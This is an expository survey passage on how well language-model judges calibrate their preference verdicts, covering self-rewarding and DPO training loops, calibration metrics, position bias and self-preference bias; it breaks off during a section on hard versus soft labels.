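# Calibration in language models trained on their own preference judgments

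## What does it mean for a preference judgment to be calibrated?

A preference judgment is a verdict that one of two answers to the same prompt is better than the other. Language models now produce these judgments in bulk to grade other models and supply training data, and some models train on the judgments they make of their own answers. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80% of the judgments it marks as 80% certain are correct.

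Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue at noon and red at sunset. Answer A explains that air scatters short wavelengths more strongly than long ones, and that evening light passes through more air. Answer B makes only the point about scattering. A language model judging the two answers returns "80% A". A single comparison cannot refute that figure, because it allows for B to be better one time in five. To test it, we have to collect many comparisons with the same figure and check whether the favoured answer was better in about 80% of them. This requires a standard for "better", and people who write about calibrated judges do not all use the same one.

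### One round of the loop

In a self-judging loop, one model serves as both the judge and the policy, which is the model that writes the answers and is being trained. In each round, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, and the same model, given a judging prompt, compares or scores them. A script turns the results into preference pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Training then raises the probability of the winners relative to the losers, and the updated model takes both roles in the next round. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, in which the model writes four answers per prompt, scores each answer three times, and averages the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then form the pair.

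That recipe discards the judge's uncertainty before training. It treats an average score of 5.0 against 1.0 the same as 4.3 against 4.0, giving the winner a target of 1 and the loser a target of 0. These targets are called hard labels. A soft label keeps the judge's probability, so an 80% probability that A is better becomes a target of 0.8.

### From scores to probabilities

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a single score $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

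$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A verdict of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a score difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The model is a strong assumption because it requires score differences to add. If A beats B at 80% and B beats C at 80%, then A must beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. The combined preferences of people with different tastes may not fit this pattern.

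Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, applies Bradley-Terry without a separate model to produce the scores. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score

$$s(y)=\beta\,\log\Bigl(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training, and $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the policy to that reference. The score of an answer is thus $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the answer has become. Training minimises

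$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr),$$

averaged over the preference pairs, with $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

If the formula gives the judge's favourite probability $p$ and the soft label is $q$, the loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. For a label of 0.8, this means a score difference of 1.39, and a larger difference increases the loss. With a hard label, $q=1$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which takes its preference labels from a model that reads a list of written principles, used soft labels, but the standard DPO formula doesn't allow for them.

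### Calibration and discrimination

Imagine a judge that has compared 100 pairs, and someone who then established for each pair which answer was better.

| Stated confidence | Comparisons | Right verdicts | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 30 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 4 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

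$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k-\text{confidence}_k\bigr| = 0.4(0.30)+0.2(0.15)+0.4(0.04)=0.166.$$

Researchers usually group confidences into fixed intervals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ten intervals of width 0.1. The choice of intervals matters somewhat because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same interval cancel out.

The judge in the table is badly overconfident, but its verdicts are right more often when its confidence is higher. This ability to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right is called discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the confidence values. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. This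 judge scores 0.77.

Now consider a second judge that reaches the same 73 correct verdicts but assigns 73% confidence to every verdict. All its verdicts fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report ECE in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* but don't use it to decide any comparison.

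Proper scoring rules score probabilities so that a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting its true probability. The simplest is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It needs no bins, which is part of why *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) makes it a headline measure for pairwise judges. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.198 and the lazy judge 0.197, because the first judge's overconfidence cancels out the benefit of its ranking. Relabelling its three levels of confidence as 50%, 75% and 95% lowers its score to 0.157, while no relabelling can improve the lazy judge's score.

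Relabelling of this sort corrects the numbers without changing the order. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proves that a strictly increasing transformation of a judge's scores never changes which candidate ranks first. The most familiar such transformation is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted constant. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it surprisingly effective for classifiers. The paper also found that calibration could get worse while the error rate went down, so rising accuracy is poor evidence of good calibration.

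Real judges can have low calibration error but poor discrimination, or the reverse. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. When the model stated its confidence as a number, ECE was 0.073, but AUROC was 0.472, so its confidence did not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. The probabilities of its output tokens on the same verdicts had nearly twice the calibration error, 0.138, but an AUROC of 0.735. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge separated right from wrong answers to hard mathematics problems well (AUROC 0.89), but gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. That result concerns the correctness of single answers, not preferences, and it comes from a company testing its own judge, though the finding is not a favorable one.

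Whether a training loop needs calibrated probabilities or only a correct ranking depends on how it uses the verdicts. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best and worst of four answers. Calibration matters if the loop discards verdicts below 90% confidence or trains on soft labels, because it then uses the probabilities themselves.

### Checked against what?

The table took for granted that someone could say which answer was better. There are at least three things this could mean.

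When a judge gives answer A a probability of 80%, the number can mean that 80% of people would prefer A. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from a given population prefers one answer to the other. A judge should then report 50% on a pair that splits annotators evenly and 80% where four in five agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes the same assumption, treating one person's label as a random draw from the population's preference. On this reading, a judge with perfect knowledge of the raters would still report 80%, because that is the share of them who prefer A.

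Such splits are common, and few of them look like careless mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Verbosity, format, complexity, vague prompts and similar matters of taste influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. The choice of annotators also matters. The three judges in *Whose Gold?* (2026) all agreed more with the majority of paid crowd workers than with the majority of experts, by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, so a judge's same outputs can be better calibrated to one pool than to the other.

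A judge's measured calibration depends on whether it is scored against individual raters or the majority label. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on each of 100 pairs, and a judge reports 80% for the popular answer each time. Its ECE is zero against individual raters but 0.20 against majority labels, because the popular answer then counts as correct every time and the judge looks underconfident, even though it reported the split accurately. Many benchmarks keep only the majority label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves a related result, that the optimal judge predicts the majority vote when scored on accuracy and the mean of the annotations when scored on squared error.

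Preference judgments can also be calibrated against the facts. Some pairs contain one correct answer and one incorrect answer, as do the 350 pairs in the JudgeBench benchmark. An 80% judgment on such a pair describes how often the judge is right across all the pairs where it reports 80%, not a split within the pair itself. A better-informed judge would move towards 0 or 100%. The two standards can conflict. If four in five readers prefer a fluent wrong answer, a judge that gives it 80% is calibrated to the readers but badly wrong about the facts.

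A judgment can also be compared with the judge's own verdict when it is asked again. This is the easiest of the three comparisons to make, since it needs no people and no answer key. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable of the models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed about 11 repeat trials, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

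A judge can pass this test perfectly without being calibrated to readers or facts. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that it picks A on a fresh run. Any judge that reports $q(x)$ as its confidence is calibrated to itself, whatever the function $q$. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer and reports 100% confidence will give the same verdict on every run, so its ECE against its own future verdicts is zero. If readers prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, its ECE against readers is 0.40. If length is unrelated to correctness, its ECE against the facts is 0.50. If this judge is used in a training loop, the policy learns to write longer answers and the judge keeps agreeing with itself, because no step of the round checks its verdicts against readers or facts.

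A judge that always favours position A would get a perfect test-retest score, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity*. They found a milder version of this problem among the 16 judges they tested for both repeatability and position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, but they also strongly favoured answers in one position, by 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split, respectively. The runs used temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability was easy to achieve.

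Repeated sampling can expose errors that vary from sample to sample, but models often repeat the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all agree with the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models with the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on; on one mathematics set, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Both papers study answers to questions, but it is natural to infer that repeated preference judgments share mistakes in the same way. More directly on preferences, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared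 the spread of model judges' verdicts with the spread of human verdicts on 961 MT-Bench items. The correlations were weak in most settings, and there was none for Llama-3.1-8B when it compared answers in pairs, so variation in a judge's verdicts is a poor guide to whether people would disagree.

### What 50% should mean

Bradley-Terry assigns equal scores to two equally good answers, and therefore a 50% probability that either is preferred. But 50% can be the right probability in several different situations. Every rater may be indifferent. Half may strongly prefer A and half B, as when one answer is terse and the other thorough. Or one answer may be right, but the judge cannot tell which. The probability alone does not distinguish these cases, and when both answers to a factual question are correct, factual correctness does not determine a preference at all.

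Reward models, which learn to score answers from human preferences, tend not to give probabilities near 50%. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority labels, the probability it gave to the higher-scoring answer averaged 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had marked as ties. Training on every individual annotation lowered the average for ties to 0.58. The higher-scoring answer's probability cannot fall below 0.5, so some of the first model's 16-point excess on ties is unavoidable noise, but probably not all of it.

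A tie in a judge's scores is also not good evidence that two answers are equal. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100 and then compare the same answers directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Where the scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference labels, the direct comparison nearly always picked an answer, and it picked the right one 78.5% of the time. The scores tied so often because the judge used only about 20 distinct values. *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes the opposite risk, that a forced choice between two answers can overstate the evidence that they differ in quality.

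Position bias can also produce a probability of 50%. Badshah and colleagues sensibly ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. A judge that always picks the first answer then ends up at exactly 50%, even if one answer is much better. This error is at least harmless in training, because a soft label of 0.5 makes DPO keep the two answers' scores equal, while a hard label would train the model at full strength on a preference that came only from the order. Badshah and colleagues also leave ties out of their test data, a common simplification, so their calibration figures don't cover the pairs for which 50% would have been correct.

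### Where the number comes from

A model's confidence in a verdict is not stored in one place, and four ways of reading it give four different numbers.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a judge's confidence. When the judge is about to output "A" or "B", the software reads the probability of each token. Small formatting details can make these probabilities unreliable. In *Whose Gold?*, probabilities taken after the scaffolding that normally surrounds the judge's rating matched its generated labels 94.6% of the time, while probabilities for a bare digit matched 47.2% of the time. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the final probabilities also depend on that reasoning, which often strongly implies the winner.

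Repeated sampling runs the judge many times and counts votes. For a one-token verdict at temperature 1, this is only a slow way to estimate the token probability. When the judge reasons first, it averages over different lines of argument. The count also depends on the temperature, and at temperature 0 nearly every judge will look nearly certain. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

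The judge can also state a probability in words. Landesberg compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. Where the token probabilities for A averaged 98%, A won 61% of the time. Where the stated probabilities for A averaged 88%, A won 76% of the time. Stated probabilities also did best among the untrained methods in Li and colleagues' tests, provided the judge reasoned first. With Gemma-2-9B as judge, ECE was 0.087 for probabilities stated after reasoning, 0.118 for those stated at once, 0.129 for token probabilities and 0.137 for 30 sampled votes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stood in for the population by answering under randomly chosen personas, so these figures are better evidence of how the methods compare than of calibration to people. A low ECE may also, once again, come from probabilities that don't distinguish one pair from another. Across the four models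 and three benchmarks in Badshah and colleagues' main tests, the AUROC of stated probabilities never rose above about 0.50, the level of chance, while that of token probabilities ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

The last reading needs no judging prompt. Any policy with a reference model implies a preference probability for any pair of answers, through the DPO formula:

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right).$$

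This implied probability is an odd measure of confidence. When the policy starts as a copy of its reference, the implied probability is 50% for every pair, even if one response is much better than the other. It also depends on $\beta$, which the engineer chooses. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, an implied 80% for A means that the odds of writing A over B have grown by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million, relative to the reference. Over a few hundred tokens, that is a slight change per token. The implied probability need not match the one the same model reports under a judging prompt. The model can report 95% for A when its implied probability is 55%, and training on that pair with DPO acts directly only on the implied probability.

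## How well calibrated is a model's judgment before it trains on itself?

A model usually enters a self-judging loop after two stages of training. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of ordinary text. Instruction and preference training then turn it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. Models tend to be well calibrated after the first stage and overconfident after the second. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it applies only indirectly to preference judgments.

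### Pretrained models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples ("few-shot") instead of none ("zero-shot").

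The question format mattered a good deal. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. Listing the options also removes an ambiguity, because a model that answers freely has to divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and other ways of writing the same answer. Pairwise preference judgments have the favourable format, with two labelled options and a one-token verdict. This gives some reason for optimism about pretrained judges, but these questions tested knowledge of facts, not of what readers prefer.

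The same researchers then asked models to judge their own answers. A model answered a question freely, then saw the question and its answer together and chose between "True" and "False". The probability of "True", which they called P(True), was poorly calibrated zero-shot and mostly sat near 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples seemed to improve calibration much more than AUROC, so the models could already tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent but assigned them poorly calibrated probabilities.

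Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. The first explanation seems plausible, since a model rarely writes an answer that it would clearly reject.

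### After preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly less so. The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration in an RLHF model, and they largely corrected it with temperature scaling, using the same temperature of 2.5 for three different tests. This suggests that the model's probabilities had become too extreme but stayed mostly in the right order. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

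Newer models show the same pattern, with large differences between them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured ECE on MMLU for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models. It tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

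| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose by about 16 points from the first column to the last, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Most of the increase in ECE came from the tuning and only a little from the template. Within each family the larger model ended up better calibrated, but Gemma 3 27B was worse calibrated than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

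Reward models are part of the cause. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. The stated confidences were spread out before preference training and bunched at the top of the scale afterwards. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer.

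A policy trained against such a reward model learns to state high confidence regardless of what it knows. In Leng and colleagues' PPO runs, ECE rose and AUROC fell, though accuracy generally improved. The fall in AUROC is worse than the miscalibration that a temperature of 2.5 could correct, because rescaling the confidence scores cannot reverse it.

Reward models still favor confident answers over hedged ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard leaderboard. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

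DPO can also make a model overconfident, even though it has no separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that DPO fits the probability that one answer beats another, not the probability that the model should assign to writing an answer. Learning to rank the pairs shifts the model's output probabilities towards the preferred answers, and no term in the loss keeps those probabilities in line with how often such answers are right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident.

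### Current judges

Measurements on actual preferences are scarcer. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports the best-looking ones, but only after fitting each judge's probabilities to human votes with one constant per judge. Compared with human votes, seven of the eight judges had an ECE between 0.027 and 0.058. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, had an ECE of 0.10 because it was right about 10 percentage points less often than predicted at every level of confidence. These figures leave out every pair that the human or the judge called a tie.

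Without such a correction, the figures are much worse. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities across the whole range, as they were at the confident end. Where token probabilities for answer A averaged 3%, A won 31% of the time. The average error over the bins was 0.27 for token probabilities, most of which lay near 0 or 1, and 0.12 for stated ones. Stated probabilities did worst in the upper middle of the range, where they averaged 69% for A but A won 46% of the time.

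*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls overconfidence pervasive in judges. That seems right as a general tendency, but its size depends on the questions, and some can produce underconfidence instead. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the correctness of answers, models were overconfident on logical reasoning and on spotting made-up facts, but underconfident on SciQ's science questions and the SAT's English section. A judge's calibration therefore depends on the comparisons it is given, and a figure from one set is weak evidence about another.

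### Position bias

Swapping the order of two answers can change which one a judge prefers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip. When it happens, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, so the judge's accuracy on such pairs is 50% over both orders, whatever confidence it reports.

Flips are common in small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the judge changed its verdict on them. Llama 3 8B did so in 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B in 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 25.3%. Larger and newer models generally do better. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were only 0.2 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. However, the researchers had predicted that three judges built for step-by-step reasoning would all stay within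 5 points, and only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did.

A judge that picks the first and second options equally often can still be affected by their order, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two sets of comparisons with the same model. The model leaned towards the second option by 3.6 points in one set and had a lean of only 0.3 points in the other, yet it flipped on 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs, respectively, when the order was swapped. Random variation explains little of this, since repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

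If a judge gives 80% to answer A when A comes first, that figure reflects both A's quality and any bias for or against the first position. Only asking again with B first can separate the two. This position bias is probably worse when a model judges its own answers than on most benchmarks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that earlier work found the strongest position bias on near-ties, and two answers sampled from the same policy will often be close in quality.

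The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average. What this does to the probability depends on what we average. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives each judge a position term that changes sign with the order. Suppose this term simply adds to the log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{\text{A first}}=\theta+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit} p_{\text{B first}}=\theta-b,$$

where both probabilities refer to A, $\theta$ is the judge's log-odds for A without any position effect, and $b$ is the advantage of first place. Let $\theta=b=\ln 4$, so that the judge without its bias would give A 80%. With A first it reports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and with B first it reports 50%. The average of the log-odds recovers 80%, but the average of the probabilities is 72%.

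Averaging probabilities removes the lean towards one position, but it also pulls the result towards 50%, more strongly when the bias is larger. This pull often improves the calibration of an overconfident judge. Badshah and colleagues found that uncertainty scores based on averaged probabilities had better calibration and discrimination than standard confidence measures, and the pull towards 50% may explain some of the gain in calibration.

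The benefit of averaging over both orders is clearest on pairs where the judge contradicts itself. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results and examined pairs that ended as ties because the two orders gave opposite verdicts. In about 75% of these pairs, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 both times. Averaging brings the confidence for these pairs to about 50%.

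Scoring answers one at a time, as Yuan and colleagues do in their self-rewarding loop, avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the scoring instructions can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds position bias in judging with rubrics, which are lists of criteria or score descriptions. Even for the least biased judge in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B, switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases.

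### Self-preference bias

Averaging over both orders does nothing about a judge that favours its own answers, because the judge favours them in either position. To measure this, researchers have the judge compare its own answers with another model's. If $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to its own answer, and $w$ is the share of pairs in which that answer really is better, then

$$\text{bias}=\operatorname{mean}(p)-w.$$

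*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias this way. Subtracting $w$ matters because a strong model that prefers its own answers is often right. The bias is also a calibration error, the gap between average confidence and average accuracy for the statement "my answer is better". The ECE of the model's probabilities for that statement is at least the absolute value of the bias.

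The bias has two parts. Let $a$ be the judge's average probability for its own answer on the pairs where that answer is worse, and $c$ the average where it is better. Then

$$\text{bias}=(1-w)\,a-w\,(1-c).$$

The first term is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the second is the merit it fails to recognise in them. If $w=0.6$, $a=0.5$ and $c=0.9$, the undeserved credit is 0.20, the unrecognised merit is 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.14.

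Under this definition, a judge can show bias without favouring its own answers, which is at the root of the dispute over the size of the bias. A judge that knows nothing and always gives its own answer a 50% chance of being better has a bias of +20 points if its answers are better 30% of the time, and −20 points if they are better 70% of the time. A positive bias can therefore mean either that a model favours its own answers or that a weak model cannot tell when its answer is worse.

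Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed another source of doubt, the vagueness of "better", by using criteria that a program can check. The criteria came from IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with unit tests. For each of 12 judges, they counted how often the judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models, so that a generally lenient judge would not look biased. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own.

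On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of the ratios were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench most were significant, and GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on those problems, at 97%, so it rarely passed other models' failures, which made the ratio's denominator small and the ratio large. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality. They also found it significantly more severe when judges compared responses in pairs than when they checked criteria.

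A model could show an unusually large ratio on code without favouring its own work. If it misreads a programming problem, it will write a program that fails a test, and the same misreading will make the program look correct when the model judges it. Roytburg and colleagues designed their control for this kind of case. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse, and replaced that answer with one from a different model that was also wrong or worse on the same question. If the judge gives the substitute as much credit as it gave its own answer, authorship doesn't explain that credit.

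Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN articles an average of 49.2%, and other models' inferior summaries about 18 points more. Some judges still showed a clear preference for their own answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, although this result rests on only 20 problems. The larger Qwen models also showed the effect on several other test sets.

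The control is convincing for questions with checkable answers. The results held when the researchers kept only substitutes with the same wrong answer, so they don't depend on the two answers being wrong in different ways. On open-ended tasks, other language models labeled which answers were worse, and the control removed somewhat less, about 79% for instruction following and 68% for truthfulness. The entropy of the judge's votes, which measures how evenly they split, was also about the same for its own wrong answers and for the substitutes. So the 10.4% is a fair estimate of the average share due to authorship in these older models, but a poor guide to any single judge.

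Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of about equal quality. Two outside models scored the answers, and a pair counted as equal if the scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw its own answers against others in both orders. The researchers compared how often it picked its own answer both times with a baseline, which was how often it picked a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed a difference near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against 42%. A difference near zero is not always a good sign. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer both times in 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was equally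 low, most likely because its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

The most recent models look more uniform. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from physicians and rank all eight answers to each without knowing who wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names reduced the effect by 0.09 places, so explicit authorship labels do not cause it. More likely, a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly. However, the researchers measured bias against the other judges' rankings rather than a true win rate, so an unusual but defensible taste would also count as bias.

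These results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Judges often give too much credit to their own bad answers. The older models give most of that excess credit to other models' bad answers to the same questions too, and the part that depends on authorship varies in size and even in direction.

### What an average calibration figure hides

Apparent authorship can also change a model's confidence when the text stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an MMLU question and one of its options, presented either as the assistant's own earlier answer or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. Averaged over six models, P(True) was 15.8 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own answer. The difference was 26.8 points when the models chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". P(True) was also less well calibrated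 when the option appeared as the model's own answer, with an ECE about 10 points higher.

Better self-knowledge does not seem to justify the extra confidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models from five families and found that they were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-prediction when they compared two models of similar ability.

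These experiments concern the correctness of single answers. In a self-judging loop, the model instead compares two answers, usually both placed in the user's message, which should remove much of the effect of framing. More importantly, the model wrote both answers, so if it adds the same bonus to the score of everything it writes, the bonus cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability.

Errors that the judge cannot detect do not cancel out. If answer A contains a mistake that the model also makes as a judge, it does not mark A down, and it may confidently choose A over a sound answer B because of A's style. Roytburg and colleagues separate this kind of error from self-preference, since the judge would also miss it in another model's answer. Such errors matter more for the self-training loop than the favouritism that remains after the study controls for them.

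An overall calibration figure can hide poor calibration on a judge's own answers. In a made-up example, a judge reports 80% confidence on each of 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 pairs, both answers come from other models, and the judge is right 82% of the time. In the other 100, both answers are its own, and it is right 62% of the time. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its ECE on its own answers is 0.18. A self-judging loop consists entirely of pairs of the model's own answers, so this judge would begin its first round with 80% confidence and 62% accuracy. None of the studies above measured a judge's calibration separately on such pairs.

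## Why would training on one's own verdicts change one's confidence?

Training a judge on its own verdicts can amplify any overconfidence it starts with. It can also make a perfectly calibrated judge miscalibrated, and this case shows the effect of the training itself most clearly.

Suppose a calibrated model compares 1,000 pairs of answers and, in each pair, gives one answer, A, a 70% chance of being better. Because the model is calibrated, A is the better answer in 700 of the pairs. If the model is then trained only on its own verdicts about these pairs, the effect on its 70% confidence depends on how the training loop turns each verdict into a label.

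### Three ways to label a 70% verdict

The arithmetic below is simplified. It assumes that each comparison has its own adjustable probability $p$ for A, so training on one comparison doesn't affect the others. It also assumes that training fits the labels completely, and that the labels add no information about which answer is better to what the model already had. The first assumption is false for real networks, which share weights between comparisons, and this matters a great deal.

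Suppose the loop uses soft labels, so the target is 0.7. The loss is lowest where $p$ equals the target, and the model starts there, so training doesn't change $p$. The same holds for the Brier score and any other strictly proper scoring rule. A calibrated judge therefore stays calibrated, and a judge that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time keeps its 10-point gap.

With hard labels, the target for the favoured verdict is 1, so training keeps pushing $p$ upwards. The model's confidence approaches 100%, but it still favours A in all 1,000 comparisons and A is still better in only 700 of them, so the gap between confidence and accuracy approaches 30 points.

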